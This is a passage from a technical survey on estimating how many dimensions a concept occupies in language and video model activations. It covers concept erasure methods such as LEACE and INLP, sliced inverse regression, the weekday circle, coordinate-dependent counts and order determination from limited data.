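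It remains to express this in the original coordinates. The coordinate of a whitened activation along mᵢ is

mᵢ·W(x − μ) = [Σₓ⁻¹(μᵢ − μ)]·(x − μ)

SIR's directions in the original space are therefore the span of Σₓ⁻¹(μᵢ − μ), and LEACE sets exactly the coordinates along these directions to their averages. It leaves every whitened coordinate perpendicular to them unchanged, so it also misses anything that SIR misses.

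Parts of this link appear in work on linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating groups. *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2019) uses the connection between discriminant analysis and SIR to carry results from one to the other. Naowarat and colleagues include both discriminant analysis and LEACE among their five estimators, and they describe LEACE as the covariance between activations and labels with whitening added.

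In the example, LEACE sets X₁ to zero and leaves X₂ and X₃ unchanged, so a linear probe scores 50%. The two clouds still differ in spread along X₂, and the best rule for telling them apart puts the cut-off where their bell curves cross, at x₂² = (9/4) ln 3, or 1.57 units from the centre. This rule correctly classifies 88% of the round cloud and 60% of the tall cloud, or about 74% of points overall. Before the edit, the best possible probe, which uses both X₁ and X₂, is right about 88.5% of the time. LEACE therefore removes less than half of the advantage over guessing, even though its erasure is perfect by the linear standard.

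By contrast, one direction is enough for the tilted ovals from the covariance example, where the classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance and different means. SIR finds the direction with weights in the ratio 5 to −3, the same weights that LEACE uses, and this line is the entire central subspace. After LEACE, the two classes have identical distributions, so no probe can tell them apart. For a yes/no concept, the first two answers disagree only when the classes differ in something besides their means.

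In statistics, the assumption that the means capture everything is called the coverage condition. *Sparse sliced inverse regression for high dimensional data analysis* defines it as the condition that the vectors a method computes, once multiplied by Σₓ⁻¹, span the whole central subspace. The paper notes that researchers commonly assume this and that it may be reasonable in many applications. It fails for the round and tall clouds. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the sufficient dimension, which is two in this example, separately from the rank of the covariance between activations and labels, which is one.

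The difference in covariance also matters in practice. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) developed an erasure method that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and edits the activations to defeat it. The best version they tested first runs LEACE to remove the difference in means, then projects out two leading directions of the difference between the class covariances before training any probes. They evaluated the method on 13 language models and on image representations.

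### What the estimators assume

The directions that SIR and SAVE return belong to the central subspace only if the data meet certain conditions. *Bayesian inverse regression for dimension reduction with small datasets* (2019) states the two that SAVE needs:

- Linearity: E[X | BᵀX] is a linear function of BᵀX, where B spans the central subspace.
- Constant variance: Var(X | BᵀX) is the same for every value of BᵀX.

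SIR needs only the first condition. Normally distributed data satisfy both, but normality isn't required. The round and tall clouds together are not normally distributed, yet they satisfy both conditions because the only coordinate outside the central subspace is independent noise.

Linearity means that the mean of each other coordinate is a linear function of the coordinates in the central subspace. Suppose that X₁ is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability and that the label is "yes" only when X₁ is 2. A second coordinate, X₂, violates linearity because its mean is 1 when X₁ is 1 and 0 otherwise. It also has Gaussian noise with a variance of 1/9. The label depends only on X₁, so the central subspace is the X₁ axis. But the mean of X₂ is 0 for "yes" and 0.5 for "no", and SIR returns the direction (3, −2), about 34 degrees from that axis.

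Tian warns that skewed data and data with several peaks often violate the linearity condition, which can severely bias SIR. Pautrel and Portier (2026), in *Riemannian Stochastic Optimization for Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, say more generally that the conditions often fail in practice. Neither paper studies language model activations, but there is no obvious reason to expect those activations to meet the conditions.

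SAVE goes wrong in a similar way when the constant variance condition fails. If X₃ became noisier as X₁ grew, the class with higher values of X₁ would also have a larger spread along X₃. SAVE would then include X₃, even though X₃ adds no information about the class once X₁ is known.

These are errors if the aim is to find the central subspace, but they can help with erasure. In the curve example, setting X₁ to a constant would leave X₂ unchanged. The mean of X₂ would still differ between the classes, so a linear probe would still do better than guessing. LEACE instead removes the (3, −2) coordinate, after which no linear probe does better than guessing. Its guarantee requires neither condition. Likewise, if an edit removed only X₁, one could still infer something about the label from the changing noise in X₃.

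The central subspace contains enough information to predict the label, but erasure has to remove everything that predicts it, including redundant information outside that subspace. If the activations as a whole are normally distributed, their whitened coordinates are independent, so projecting out the central subspace in the whitened space leaves nothing that depends on the label.

### Pairs of points and gradients

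Directional regression, from 2007, combines information about means and spreads by comparing pairs of points. For each pair of classes, it subtracts a random whitened activation in one class from a random whitened activation in the other, and averages the outer product of the difference with itself. If the activations didn't depend on the label, this average would be 2I for every pair. Directional regression squares each pair's deviation from 2I, averages the squares over pairs, and takes the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. For the round and tall clouds, that matrix is diag(1, 1.28, 0), so the two real directions get much more similar weights than in SAVE. The method still relies on conditions like those for SIR and SAVE.

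Like SIR and SAVE, directional regression finds nothing when two classes have the same mean and variance, even if they differ in other ways. Suppose one class has a standard normal distribution and the other consists of points at exactly +1 and −1 in equal numbers. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but checking whether a point is at exactly +1 or −1 identifies its class every time.

Gradient methods avoid this problem by starting from a prediction of the label. Let g(x) be the average label at activation x, which for a yes/no label is the probability of "yes". Its gradient ∇g(x) is the direction in which that probability rises fastest. If g depends only on a few coordinates BᵀX, the gradient at every point lies in the span of B. The average gradient outer product collects these gradients in one matrix:

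E[∇g(X) ∇g(X)ᵀ]

Averaging the product of each gradient and its own transpose gives a matrix whose eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues span the central mean subspace. For a yes/no label, this is the same as the central subspace. For the round and tall clouds, the gradient points along (2, −0.89x₂, 0). A plain average of gradients would lose the second coordinate, because positive and negative values of x₂ are equally common and cancel. Multiplying each gradient by its own transpose prevents this, much as squaring does in SAVE.

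Methods based on gradients don't need a linearity condition, but they do require estimating the gradients. The older method fits a small linear regression around each data point. Pautrel and Portier explain that this becomes difficult in high dimensions, where even a large data set has few points close to any given one.

Another option is to train a flexible predictor and differentiate it. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that for a neural network layer with weights W, WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product with respect to the layer's input. In fully connected networks trained on 121 classification tasks, the median correlation between the two was above 0.85. They also built the recursive feature machine, a learning method that alternates between fitting a predictor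 and using its gradients to reweight the inputs.

The gradients of a trained predictor reflect only the information it uses, which can be less than the data contain. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network on images that joined a photograph to a handwritten digit, either of which could be used to predict the label. The network relied on the digit and largely ignored the photograph. Erasing only the directions taken from one probe's gradients may therefore leave behind a redundant copy of the concept, which a new probe trained after the edit could find.

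### The days of the week

The arguments for larger subspaces so far depend on differences in spread and shape. Concepts with many values provide a separate argument, because their class means can form a figure that does not fit on a line. The best-known example is the circle formed by the days of the week.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature with several dimensions can't be broken down into simpler features. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could form a feature of the first kind. Separate directions for each breed of dog would form one of the second kind, since a dog has only one breed. A circle can't be split in either way. A point's horizontal position on the circle limits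 its vertical position to at most two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and no rotation changes that.

Real features rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also measured how reducible features are. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. After grouping similar directions into clusters, they found circles for weekdays and months in both models. In GPT-2, the cluster for weekdays ranked 9th out of 1,000 on a combined score for irreducibility, the cluster for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the cluster for months ranked 28th.

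To test whether models use the circles, they asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as what day is two days from Monday. They fitted a circle within the five directions in which the activations varied most, then moved the activation to a different day's position on the circle and set its components outside the circle's plane to their averages. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about the other day. Two dimensions were therefore enough to specify which day the question was about.

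Engels and colleagues were unsure why they had not found more interpretable features of this kind. The weekday circle is also weak evidence about concepts with two values, such as gender or truth.

Two dimensions don't fully describe even the weekdays. In text, how often two months appear near each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) traced the circles to this regularity in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They proved that the coordinates of the months are sine and cosine waves in word embeddings trained on such statistics. The slowest wave goes around once per cycle and produces the circle. Faster waves go around two, three or more times and add further pairs of dimensions. When the cycle contains many words and their associations fade slowly with distance, the second pair has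 roughly half the amplitude of the first. The predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal representations of a large language model.

Seven days allow three such pairs of waves, or six dimensions, which is the k − 1 limit for SIR and LEACE. On the second pair, each day is two sevenths of the way around a circle from the day before, so the seven days still land on seven different points. Trying to erase the weekday by projecting out only the plane of the familiar circle could therefore leave every day distinguishable. For months, the second pair would merge those that are six months apart, such as January and July, but the other waves would still separate them.

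These circles are hard to disrupt. When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, the circle survived. They attribute this to the months' associations with the many other words that the time of year affects. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry. For example, the symmetries of major and minor chords lead to the circle of fifths in learned chord embeddings.

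If the statistics of the text are enough to produce a circle, finding one does not show that a model calculates with it. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions by ordinary addition. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they transferred the relevant part of the activations from a month question into a plain addition problem, the model output the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never output a month. At the position where the model gives its answer, the sum was present by layer 18, but a circle did not reliably appear until layers 22 to 25.

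This is compatible with the earlier interventions by Engels and colleagues, which changed the circle at the word for the starting day. Feucht and colleagues also found a circle there. The model can read the starting day from a circle without performing the addition by moving around that circle.

Feucht and colleagues also trained subspaces to control which month or weekday the model used in its calculation. They tried up to eight dimensions, and eight worked best. This is a reason not to assume that the concept occupies only the circle's two dimensions throughout the model, though it doesn't prove that eight are necessary, since a larger subspace gives the training procedure more freedom.

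Researchers have also disagreed about what lies between the days on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted the activation slightly towards Sunday, suggesting that the circle might represent time continuously. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes steering along curves fitted through such activations instead of in straight lines, and reports that distances along the curve match changes in the model's output.

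Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the weekday circle is continuous in three models and found seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at a constant speed, the output of Llama-3.1-8B changed little near each day and quickly in between. Steering near the output produced smoother changes, which may explain the earlier result. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size to clock times. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a step of the same length along a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours, which indicates that time of day has a separate direction.

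Sentences that left the day uncertain did not produce activations in the gaps between days either. With "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", for example, the activation stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days, and in such sentences it moved inwards as the odds became more even. The weekday plane therefore holds two quantities, with the angle giving the day and the distance from the centre reflecting confidence in it. A steering vector that targets the point on the ring halfway between Monday and Tuesday is aimed at a point that represents neither a time between the two days nor doubt about which one is meant.

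## The case that the count depends on how one counts

Researchers often count the rounds that iterative null-space projection (INLP) takes to remove a concept, and treat that count as the number of dimensions the concept occupies. Jin and colleagues prove that the count can change even when the concept stays the same. In their examples, the labels and the information in the activations stay fixed and only the coordinates change, like a map redrawn on slanted axes. The count rises from one to two in their simplest example and from two to eight in another.

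### Five quantities called dimension

Jin and colleagues separate five quantities that can all pass for the dimension of a concept:

- The generating dimension is the number of hidden variables in the rule that produces the label.
- The sufficient linear dimension is the dimension of the central subspace.
- The cross-covariance rank is the number of independent columns in the matrix of covariances between activations and labels. LEACE removes this many directions.
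- The iterative erasure count is the number of rounds that a procedure such as INLP completes before its stopping rule ends it.
- The guarding rank is the smallest rank of a linear edit that meets a stated standard of erasure, where the rank is the number of independent directions in which the edit moves activations.

Different ways of counting dimensions can give different numbers. If students pass when their exam and coursework marks add up to more than 100, the rule uses two variables but needs only one linear coordinate, their sum. The position of a clock hand depends on one angle, but representing it in a linear subspace takes two coordinates, the angle's sine and cosine.

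For the round cloud and the tall cloud, the guarding rank is one if only linear probes have to fail, and two if the edited activations must be independent of the label. INLP with linear probes stops after one round in this example, which is too few for independence, so an iterative count can be too low as well as too high.

### One label, two counts

The simplest example starts from two independent standard normal variables, S and N. The label is the sign of S, and the activation is

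X = (S + aN, N)

where a sets how much of N leaks into the first coordinate. Changing a is a shear, which slides each point sideways in proportion to its height, like pushing the top of a deck of cards. It loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first always recovers S.

At a = 0 the activation is (S, N). The best least-squares probe points along (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves only N, so the count is one.

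At a = 1 the activation is (S + N, N). The best probe now points along (1, −1) and classifies every point correctly, because the first coordinate minus the second is S. Projecting out (1, −1) orthogonally replaces both coordinates with their average, (S + 2N)/2. Take two points with N = 0.5. The one with S = 1 moves from (1.5, 0.5) to (1, 1), and the one with S = −1 moves from (−0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0), so they remain distinct after the edit. The remaining value has a correlation of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with S, and a second probe is right about 65% of the time. Removing that probe's direction sets both coordinates to zero. The count is two, although one number still determines the label and the other four quantities each still equal one.

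The oblique projection that LEACE makes finishes in one step:

x′ = x − (x₁ − x₂)(1, 0) = (x₂, x₂)

Both example points land on (0.5, 0.5), and in general only N remains. The direction (1, 0) comes from multiplying the probe's weights by the activations' covariance matrix, which has variances of 2 and 1 and a covariance of 1.

Jin and colleagues prove that the count is two for every nonzero a, and that ridge regression, which penalises large weights, doesn't help at any finite strength. In a larger example, with a target of two numbers and activations of eight coordinates, removing one direction at a time took two rounds both in the original coordinates and after a rotation. When they stretched the space so that its longest axis was at least three times its shortest, it took eight rounds in every trial, which removed all eight dimensions. Removal based on the covariance took two rounds each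 time.

The theorem concerns whole numbers, and the remainder behind the extra round can be tiny. In the two-dimensional example, its correlation with S is

a / √(a² + (1 + a²)²)

which is largest at a = 1. At a = 0.1 or a = 10, the second probe is right only about 53% of the time. A researcher who stopped whenever accuracy fell below 55% would report a count of one, which happens to be the better answer.

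### Carrying the metric along

Orthogonal removal needs a rule for which directions are perpendicular, and a shear changes the answer. Such a rule is a metric, which one can write as a positive-definite matrix G. A removal step with probe weights w is then

x′ = x − (w·x) Gw / (w·Gw)

This is ordinary orthogonal projection when G is the identity matrix, and the oblique projection above when G is the covariance matrix of the activations.

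Jin and colleagues prove that if a researcher changes coordinates to z = Ax and rewrites the metric G as AGAᵀ, the procedure runs identically in both coordinate systems, with the same probe scores after every round and the same final count. The result also requires the probe to transform consistently, including any penalty on its weights and any rule for breaking ties. The covariance matrix meets the condition on the metric automatically, because the covariance of Ax is AΣₓAᵀ, but the identity matrix meets it only when A is a rotation or reflection.

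The theorem makes the count consistent but doesn't determine which count is right. If we adopt ordinary perpendicularity at a = 0 and carry it along, the count is one at every a. If we adopt it at a = 1 and carry it back, the count is two at every a. Jin and colleagues therefore present the covariance only as one choice that transforms correctly when the coordinates change, not as the true geometry of a concept. Even that advantage can be lost in practice, because when data are scarce, researchers often stabilise an estimated covariance by pulling it towards the identity, which makes the result depend on the coordinates again.

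### Simulated angles and a video model

The criticism targets inferences like the one Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) drew in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*. They studied V-JEPA 2 and a similar model, both trained to fill in missing parts of videos, and ran a procedure much like INLP for several physical properties. At the depth where the information first became accessible, telling physically possible videos from impossible ones took about 20 directions. Telling which way an object moved took 40 to 50 at that depth and up to 80 near the output. They treated these counts as evidence that the models spread physical variables over many dimensions instead of storing them compactly, as a physics engine would.

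Jin and colleagues applied the published stopping rule to simulated data with a known answer. A probe had to predict the sine and cosine of an angle from activations with four coordinates. The first two coordinates were the sine and cosine with two noise variables mixed in at strength a, and the last two were the noise variables themselves. With 4,000 samples and no mixing, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. At each of five settings of a from 0.5 to 2, it ran at least two rounds in all 20 runs.

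At a = 0.25 it stopped after one round every time, as the formula for the remainder predicts. The stopping rule accepts a probe only if it explains at least 10% of the variance in held-out data. Squaring the correlation above gives 5% at a = 0.25, 14% at a = 0.5 and 20% at a = 1. The measured averages were 13.4% at a = 0.5 and 19.5% at a = 1. With only 1,000 samples, 15 of the 20 runs at a = 1 reached a second round.

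At a = 1, the runs averaged 5.75 rounds, even though Jin and colleagues capped them at eight. Each round removes two directions, so counting them all would give more than eleven directions in a four-dimensional space. The rounds therefore overlap, probably because each new probe's weights lie partly in directions already removed, so the projection removes only some of what is left.

They then tested real activations from V-JEPA 2, with 1,024 numbers per photograph. The concept was whether a hand in the photograph is touching an object. They applied five invertible maps that stretched some directions ten times as much as others, removed directions in the new coordinates, and mapped the result back before training a new probe. Before any removal, the probe's AUC was 0.822 with or without the maps. After ten removals, it was 0.665 in the original coordinates and averaged 0.776 with the maps.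 The AUC was higher with the maps in all 25 combinations of map and data split. In a related test, 20 random rotations did not change the result, nor did stretching when removal used the covariance.

No one would apply such maps in ordinary work, but standardising each coordinate, a routine step, is also a change of coordinates. Another set of maps only rescaled individual coordinates. When the largest scale was ten times the smallest, the AUC after ten removals rose from 0.599 to 0.809. Standardising would have cancelled these maps, so two researchers who differ only in whether they standardise could report different counts for the same model. The experiment doesn't estimate how many dimensions the concept of touch occupies, and the labels are a poor guide to that because they depend almost entirely on whether the annotators had marked an object in the photograph.

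### Which earlier claims have to change

Jin and colleagues reinterpret the counts but leave most of the surrounding results intact. If a linear probe can't predict gender from the activations after INLP, that result still holds. *Null It Out* remarks that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions, but that doesn't follow from the result. LEACE and mean projection keep their guarantees, which never relied on an iterative count.

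For the video models, the 40 to 50 directions no longer measure how widely the models spread out the direction of motion. Joseph and colleagues' steering experiment is separate evidence that one of these directions is not enough to control the decoded angle. They tried to change the decoded direction of motion to a chosen angle. Moving the activations along one probe's direction left an average error of more than 80 degrees, while moving them along all the probe directions together reduced it to less than half a degree. A smaller set chosen in another way might still be enough, since the directions came from the same iterative procedure. They tried one such alternative, the plane in which direction-sensitive units form a circle, and it didn't steer effectively. Motion may well occupy more than two dimensions, as months do, but the count doesn't establish how many.

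An invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the cross-covariance rank and the sufficient dimension. It also preserves the guarding rank, because an edit that works in one coordinate system has an exact counterpart of the same rank in the other. The criticism therefore does not apply to the first two answers, which concern what linear probes can find and everything that can be learned from the activations.

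### Whether training fixes the coordinates

Defenders of ordinary geometry can reply that nobody studies an arbitrarily sheared network. Training produces one set of weights, and the later layers read activations in the coordinates that training produced. If those layers respond strongly to some changes in the activations and weakly to others, their responses define a metric for that network.

*Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) shows that one can multiply a layer's activations by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse without changing the network's output. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, such a change left every prediction intact but moved the cosine similarity between pairs of activations, a measure of the angle between them, by 0.13 on average. Each activation's lists of ten nearest neighbours before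 and after the change overlapped by 0.72 on average, where 1 means identical lists.

Cain's argument requires that the next step be linear, which is true at only some points in a transformer. Most current transformers rescale each residual-stream vector to a standard length before passing it to a layer. The layer's weights can compensate for a rotation, which preserves length, but generally not for a stretch that lengthens some vectors more than others. Rotations also leave the ordinary INLP count unchanged, so the reply has force in the residual stream, where researchers make most of these edits.

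A transformer determines how much to draw on each earlier token by taking dot products of vectors called queries and keys. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that in ordinary attention one can stretch the keys in any direction and shrink the queries to compensate, without changing any dot product. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which restricts this freedom but still allows different stretches in different planes. Stretching can change which directions are orthogonal without changing what the model computes, so a count of orthogonal directions in the keys is not a property of the computation.

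Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network, but they argue that anyone making a more general claim must show that the geometry is stable across training runs. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* gives some reason to hope that it is. The paper argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular in the ordinary sense, even though the training objective doesn't require it.

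### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) present the best-developed proposal for a metric that reflects meaning. A language model stores an output vector γ for every word in its vocabulary. It scores each word by taking the dot product of its γ with the final activation λ, then turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A, and every λ by the inverse of Aᵀ, leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on those probabilities, so it can't determine which directions should count as perpendicular.

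Park and colleagues choose one by appeal to meaning. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product is one that makes all such pairs of concepts perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, coordinates for separable concepts are uncorrelated. This leads to

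⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary.

A vocabulary of four words illustrates the formula, with "king" at (0, 0), "queen" at (2, 1), "roi" at (1, 2) and "reine" at (3, 3). The step for gender is (2, 1) and the step for language is (1, 2), which are about 37 degrees apart in ordinary geometry. Each coordinate has a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 1. When the inner product is weighted by the inverse of the covariance matrix, the inner product of the two steps is zero. The formula in effect whitens the word vectors, which turns the slanted parallelogram they form into a square.

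In LLaMA-2 7B, 26 of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested had a consistent direction, and most pairs of directions were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. Under the same inner product, multiplying a direction for reading a concept by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives a direction for steering it. Adding the steering vector for gender made "queen" the most likely next word after "Long live the". The same vector barely changed the relative probabilities of "King" and "king" across the test prompts.

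Using Cov(γ)⁻¹ as G in the removal formula gives an erasure procedure for the final layer. This matrix changes with the coordinates as Jin and colleagues' theorem requires, so a change of coordinates would not alter the count. The same would be true of the count from the covariance of the activations, but the two counts need not agree. The causal criterion also doesn't determine a unique metric, because it leaves d numbers free in a space with d dimensions. Park and colleagues set them all to one because they had no principle for choosing.

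The experimental support is also weaker than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the orthogonality found in this line of work appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so near-zero inner products are weak evidence that the metric reflects meaning. The steering results are better evidence because they test what the model does.

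For some models, the choice between this metric and the ordinary one may matter little. Nguyen and Leng found almost the same concept directions in LLaMA-2 chat models with either metric, but this is weak evidence because their method uses the metric only to weight pairs of examples in an average. The fairly even spread of these models' word vectors is stronger evidence, because it makes the two metrics nearly proportional. Activations can be spread far less evenly. In one of Jin and colleagues' V-JEPA 2 data sets, the variance along the widest direction was about 90,000 times the variance along the narrowest. A count based on the covariance of such activations could differ greatly from an ordinary one.

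A more basic difficulty is that the causal inner product applies to the final activation, while researchers usually erase and steer at earlier layers. In a later paper, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) treat two final activations as close if they lead to similar probabilities for the next word. They use this measure to steer with a probe while disturbing other concepts as little as possible. When they steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs, their method moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", while adding the probe's weights directly also raised the probability of unrelated words such as "to". Researchers are extending the idea to earlier layers. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) cites FishBack, a steering method that traces distances between outputs back through the network.

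Output-based distances vary from one activation to the next, because the same step can change the model's prediction a lot when two words are about equally likely and hardly at all when one word is nearly certain. Jin and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover these distances, because it assumes one fixed metric for the whole space. They also suit steering better than erasure, because a direction that barely affects the next word has almost no length under an output-based metric, even though a probe may still be able to read a person's gender from it.

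## Estimating the number of directions from limited data

The structural dimension of a concept stays the same when the coordinates change, which makes it a better target than an iterative erasure count. But it describes the whole distribution of activations, and researchers only have a sample. In a typical case, they have 500 labelled examples from a language model with 4,096 coordinates per activation. That can be enough to find one direction with a large gap between the class means, but it is far too little to measure the structural dimension without strong assumptions.

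### Reading the dimension off the eigenvalues

SIR and SAVE each produce a matrix that, with unlimited data, has one nonzero eigenvalue for each direction the method finds. In a finite sample, noise also produces positive eigenvalues. For example, suppose a researcher takes 500 examples with 100 coordinates each and shuffles their yes/no labels, so that the labels are unrelated to the activations. SIR's one nonzero eigenvalue still averages 100/499, or about 0.20, because the whitened class means differ by chance. Deciding which eigenvalues are too large to be noise is called order determination.

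Sequential tests start with the hypothesis that the dimension is zero and check whether the eigenvalues are larger than noise would explain. If they are, the next test leaves out the largest eigenvalue and checks the hypothesis that the dimension is one. This continues until a test fails to reject its hypothesis. Information criteria instead add a penalty for each extra dimension, so the result depends on the size of the penalty.

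Ye and Weiss proposed a bootstrap method in 2003 that uses the eigenvectors. It resamples the data with replacement, repeats the analysis on each resample, and measures how much the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors moves. The subspace of all the real directions stays roughly in place. Noise directions all have the same true eigenvalue, zero, so their estimated eigenvectors can point anywhere in the noise subspace and change greatly from one resample to the next. The estimate is the largest k before the movement jumps, but the researcher has to decide how big a jump counts.

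### The ladle estimator

Luo and Li (2016), in *Combining eigenvalues and variation of eigenvectors for order determination*, put the two kinds of evidence together. For n examples with p coordinates, their ladle estimator works as follows:

1. Compute the matrix from SIR, SAVE or a similar method. Call its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … and let Bₖ hold the first k eigenvectors.
2. Draw n bootstrap samples of n examples each, and compute the corresponding eigenvectors B*ₖ for every sample.
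3. For each k, average 1 − |det(BₖᵀB*ₖ)| over the bootstrap samples to get f⁰(k), with f⁰(0) = 0. For k = 1, this is one minus the size of the cosine between the two eigenvectors. For any k, it is 0 when the two subspaces coincide.
4. Rescale the movement and the eigenvalues: f(k) = f⁰(k) / (1 + Σf⁰(i)) and φ(k) = λₖ₊₁ / (1 + Σλᵢ₊₁).
5. Choose the k with the smallest f(k) + φ(k).

The φ term uses the next eigenvalue, so it stays large until k covers all the real directions. The f term becomes large once k includes noise. Both terms are small only at the true dimension.

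For example, suppose the data are the round and tall clouds with two noise coordinates added. SAVE gives sample eigenvalues of 0.64, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.01, and f⁰ is 0.05, 0.02 and 0.40 for k = 1, 2 and 3. The sum is smallest at the correct answer, two:

| k | f(k) | φ(k) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.034 | 0.130 | 0.164 |
| 2 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 0.005 | 0.277 |

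When the number of coordinates, p, is more than ten, Luo and Li consider only up to p / log p directions, because f falls again as the subspace approaches the whole space. For 4,096 coordinates, the limit would be 492.

In simulations with a true dimension of two, using SIR with 10 coordinates and 300 examples, the ladle estimator found the correct dimension in 91% of runs and two sequential tests did so in 78% and 75%. The bootstrap was right in 48% to 95% of runs, depending on the threshold for a jump. With 40 coordinates and 600 examples, neither sequential test was right in any run, because the sample eigenvalues no longer followed the distributions that the tests assume. The ladle estimator remained accurate. *Model-based sparse mixed-type PCA* (2026) still suggests it as a more inferential alternative to the usual rules of thumb.

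Luo and Li (2017), in *On order determination by predictor augmentation*, replaced the bootstrap by appending random noise coordinates to every example and checking how much of each eigenvector falls on them. Real directions put almost no weight on the added coordinates, while noise directions spread their weight across real and added coordinates alike. With 600 coordinates and 300 examples, this method found the correct dimension in every run, while the ladle estimator did so in 65%. The result is only tentatively encouraging for neural networks, because the true dimension was one, only 20 of the 600 coordinates mattered, and the simulation used a version of SIR designed for such sparse data.

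An estimate counts as correct in these simulations if it equals the rank of the method's own matrix, which may be lower than the structural dimension. No rule for counting eigenvalues can recover a direction that the matrix leaves out. In one model, the outcome is X₁² + X₂² plus noise. SIR can't detect this symmetric pattern, so its matrix has rank zero, and Luo and Li treat zero as the correct answer even though the central subspace has two dimensions.

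### More coordinates than examples

Lin, Zhao and Liu (2015), in *On consistency and sparsity for sliced inverse regression in high dimensions*, proved that the SIR estimate converges to the central subspace if and only if the ratio of coordinates to examples, p/n, goes to zero. If the ratio approaches a positive value instead, the expected angle between the estimated and true directions does not shrink to zero, even with only one direction to find and independent standard normal coordinates. In their simulations, the angle grew steadily as the ratio rose from 0.01 to 4. With 4,096 coordinates and 500 examples, the ratio is 8.2, about twice the largest they simulated.

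The size of the error is easy to work out for a yes/no label. Take two equally common classes whose coordinates are uncorrelated with a variance of 1, and whose means are a distance Δ apart. Sampling noise gives each coordinate of the estimated difference in means a variance of 4/n. Over p coordinates, this adds up to a squared length of 4p/n, almost all of it perpendicular to the true difference, so

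tan²(angle) ≈ 4p / (nΔ²)

At Δ = 2, the best linear probe would be right 84% of the time, but the direction estimated from 500 examples would be about 71 degrees off. Getting within 10 degrees would take about 130,000 examples.

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so fewer coordinates add serious noise. Some concepts also have a much larger gap. This is presumably why Joad and colleagues could compute working refusal directions from 64 prompts. These conditions don't help much with counting directions, because the additional directions usually have small gaps, or no gap and only a difference in spread.

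Whitening is impossible with 500 activations. After subtracting their mean, they span at most 499 dimensions, so at least 3,597 directions have zero sample variance, and whitening would require dividing by that zero. A linear probe can also fit any labelling of the 500 examples perfectly, even a random one, unless the activations are aligned in a special way. SAVE has to estimate about 8.4 million distinct covariances for each class from 250 activations, which contain only about a million numbers.

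Concepts with many directions are harder still. Statisticians had long noticed that SIR often does badly when the structural dimension is above four. Huang, Tian and Lin (2023), in *On the Structural Dimension of Sliced Inverse Regression*, explained why. When the outcome is a randomly drawn smooth function of d coordinates plus noise, the smallest of the d real eigenvalues tends to shrink exponentially as d grows. They also proved a lower bound, for eigenvalues this small, on the error of every possible method. Together, the two results imply that the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as

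e^(cd) · d · p

for some positive constant c. The proof assumes that the researcher already knows d, and not knowing it only makes the problem harder. It covers continuous outcomes, so for class labels it is a guide and not a theorem.

### How the usual repairs can set the answer

Researchers normally get around these limits by running principal component analysis (PCA) first, by shrinking the covariance estimate, or by assuming that only a few coordinates matter. *Gaussian Regularized Sliced Inverse Regression* (Bernard-Michel, Gardes and Girard, 2011) showed that the first two amount to prior beliefs about where the concept's direction lies. Running PCA first assumes that it lies in the span of the m directions in which the activations vary most.

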